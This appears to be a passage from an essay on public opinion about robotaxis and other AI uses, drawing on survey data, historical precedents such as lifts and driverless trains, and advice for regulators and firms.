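Polls find widespread unease about driverless cars. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Of the 5% who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not.

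Riders are eight times as likely as non-riders to feel comfortable, but the ride may not be the whole reason, because people who already liked the idea were more likely to try it. Comfortable riders make up 2% of all adults (40% of the 5% who have ridden), and comfortable non-riders make up about 4.7%. If riding changed nobody's mind, then around 30% of the people who were already comfortable took a ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else.

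That is possible, but 30% looks high, because in February robotaxis operated in only a limited number of American cities and most people who liked the idea had no chance to try one. Riding in one probably does change some minds, but fewer than the raw figures suggest. Living in a city full of robotaxis may also reassure people who have never ridden in one. Researchers could test this by interviewing the same residents before a service opens in their city and again a year later.

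Eriksson and colleagues also found that, for nearly all of their 100 uses of AI, people with experience of a use accepted it more and saw it as less risky and less unnatural. This held even for uses by organisations, which people may have encountered without choosing to. That makes self-selection a less complete explanation, but still a possible one, since people who like AI may choose to work in places that use it.

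Being uncomfortable in a driverless car is also different from wanting to ban it. Plenty of people would hate to ride a motorcycle but don't want to stop anyone else from riding one. The question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) was only about how comfortable respondents would be riding in a driverless car. In London, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most people would feel uncomfortable, yet in a June 2026 survey for the Greater London Authority, only 42% opposed autonomous passenger vehicles, while 29% supported them.

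Londoners' reasons were mostly about performance. Their most common concerns about using the vehicles were how the cars would respond to emergencies and other unexpected situations (48%), road danger (41%) and technical failure (39%). YouGov also found that Londoners tend to believe self-driving cars will one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. People who hold both views are waiting for the cars to improve, as one would expect if their opposition is based on performance.

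An October 2025 YouGov poll in Britain is harder to interpret. It found that 22% of people would feel comfortable in a driverless taxi only in good weather, which is plainly a judgment about what the car can do. Another 59% would not feel comfortable in any situation. They may object on principle, but they could equally think the cars are dangerous even in good weather.

Robotaxis already crash much less often than human drivers on the city streets where researchers have compared them, so public opposition does not closely follow performance. It follows what people believe about performance, and most people have never seen the cars. Public confidence may rise as more people ride in them, but it could also fall after one widely reported crash.

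### Worries about jobs

Some evidence does not fit the claim that opposition to driverless cars is mostly about performance. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, British people are the most wary, with 73% uneasy. According to Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, they fear job losses most.

The results may differ from the GLA's because the questions differed. The GLA's survey asked about concerns over *using* the vehicles, and a passenger worried about drivers' wages has no particular concern about using one. Respondents also can't report a worry about wages when a poll lists only dangers as answers.

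Concern about jobs is also widespread outside Britain. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, report on surveys in 29 countries in 2024. Roughly six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery, while the Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions. But differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes, so national culture explains little of it. The question about jobs was about AI in general, so the results do not show that people dislike driverless cars because drivers would lose their jobs.

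An objection about jobs is hard to classify in Friis and Riley's scheme. It gets stronger if the machine is better and cheaper, because such a machine would replace more people, so by their test it would look like a matter of principle. Yet someone who objects only for the drivers' sake might be satisfied if the drivers kept their income, which is what most of the unions' demands are about. It would have been useful to ask people a third time, about a better and cheaper AI with a guarantee that the workers it replaced would lose no money. The occupations where support rose again would be those where people had been thinking of wages. Some of the 30% in the middle might well be among them.

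### Lifts, trains and genetically modified food

People who expect opposition to robotaxis to fade often cite lifts as a precedent. In the early twentieth century, lifts had operators, and many passengers disliked the idea of riding without one. Push-button lifts replaced the operators over several decades, and few people now think of a lift as a driverless vehicle. Any of those passengers who had told a pollster that they would never ride without an operator would have mispredicted their own behaviour.

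The comparison is too favourable to robotaxis, though. A lift runs in a closed shaft, which it doesn't share with cyclists. Owners could also remove lift operators without asking the passengers, whose only alternative to pressing the button was taking the stairs. So the disappearance of operators shows that people got used to automatic lifts, but not that they were persuaded before the operators were removed.

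Driverless trains are a closer precedent, because public opinion about them has been surveyed. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves since the 1960s, with an operator in the cab, and the Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since the 1980s. Most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. But a survey of Britain as a whole by the law firm Kennedys found that only 31% of people were comfortable with the idea of autonomous trains.

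Familiarity may explain the difference, since many Londoners have travelled on driverless trains for years. But the surveys were worded differently, and Londoners differ from other Britons in other ways too. Even with their experience of driverless trains, most Londoners would still feel uneasy in a self-driving car. They may think trains are safer because they run on rails, or they may trust only the machines they have used.

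Londoners were especially comfortable if the train had a member of staff on board, as trains on the Docklands Light Railway do. This suggests that many passengers mind losing the driver less than they mind having no staff on board. An attendant costs each passenger very little on a train carrying several hundred people, but in a taxi with one passenger an attendant costs about as much as a driver.

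Choosing precedents only from technologies that people came to accept also leaves out those that many people still oppose. Genetically modified crops have been on sale since the 1990s, and many people still refuse to eat them. Opposition to vaccines has lasted for more than two centuries, even though vaccines have become much better. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues analysed the moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, and found about as much of it in headlines about AI as in those about these two technologies. Opposition to AI will mostly disappear within a generation or two if lifts are the right precedent, but if modified crops are, a large minority will go on objecting regardless of the evidence.

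Opposition to driverless cars seems more like opposition to lifts, because people mainly complain that the cars are dangerous and few call them unnatural. Opposition to AI art seems more like opposition to genetically modified crops. Most people who object to AI art do not claim that the pictures harm viewers, just as most people who want a human judge do not claim to have counted the machine's mistakes.

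### What regulators and firms can do

Regulators have to respond differently to these objections, even when the same person makes all of them. If people fear that robotaxis will crash, a regulator can require the companies to publish comparable data and keep the cars off roads where they have not been shown to drive safely. It should not use polls as a measure of safety, because waiting until most residents felt comfortable might mean years of avoidable injuries. But a city that ignored residents' discomfort could lose their trust altogether after the first serious accident.

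Where people object on principle, a better machine will not satisfy them, but regulators can often protect their choice without a ban. A label lets people who want a human illustrator find one, and other readers can ignore it. A right to human review of a benefits decision protects claimants who want a person to answer for it. Banning machines from whole occupations is harder to justify, and choosing those occupations by how strongly the public feels would be unfair. Americans are willing to replace some workers, including cashiers and conveyor operators, even before the machines are ready. These workers need an income as much as therapists do, and may find it harder to get another job.

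The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises firms to keep people involved in morally sensitive tasks, to communicate openly, and to frame AI carefully as helping workers instead of replacing them. The first two are good advice for a bus company that might otherwise cut the attendant to save money. The third is good advice only if the company really does plan to keep its workers. If it described a plan to replace every driver as support for drivers, drivers and passengers would soon notice and feel betrayed, which is one of the reactions that Friis and Riley's repugnance scale measures.

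If experience accounts for at least some of the difference in opinion between riders and non-riders, robotaxi companies have more to gain from giving people rides than from arguing with them. In an Opinium survey, the British public seemed more open to driverless vehicles for particular practical trips than in the abstract. The share likely to use one was 28% for getting to the airport and 28% for getting to a medical appointment, both trips on which people mostly care about reaching their destination.

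Free samples are less likely to help companies that sell machine-made art. People who think AI art is wrong may enjoy a picture until they learn that a machine made it, and a better picture would only annoy them more when they found out. These companies would do better to sell to customers who don't mind, such as a producer who needs ninety seconds of music, and to tell everyone else that the work is machine-made.

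Even robotaxi companies face some objections that better driving would not resolve. A company whose cars never crashed would still have data on where its passengers live and travel. In the GLA's survey, only 17% of Londoners trusted the companies a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse personal data.
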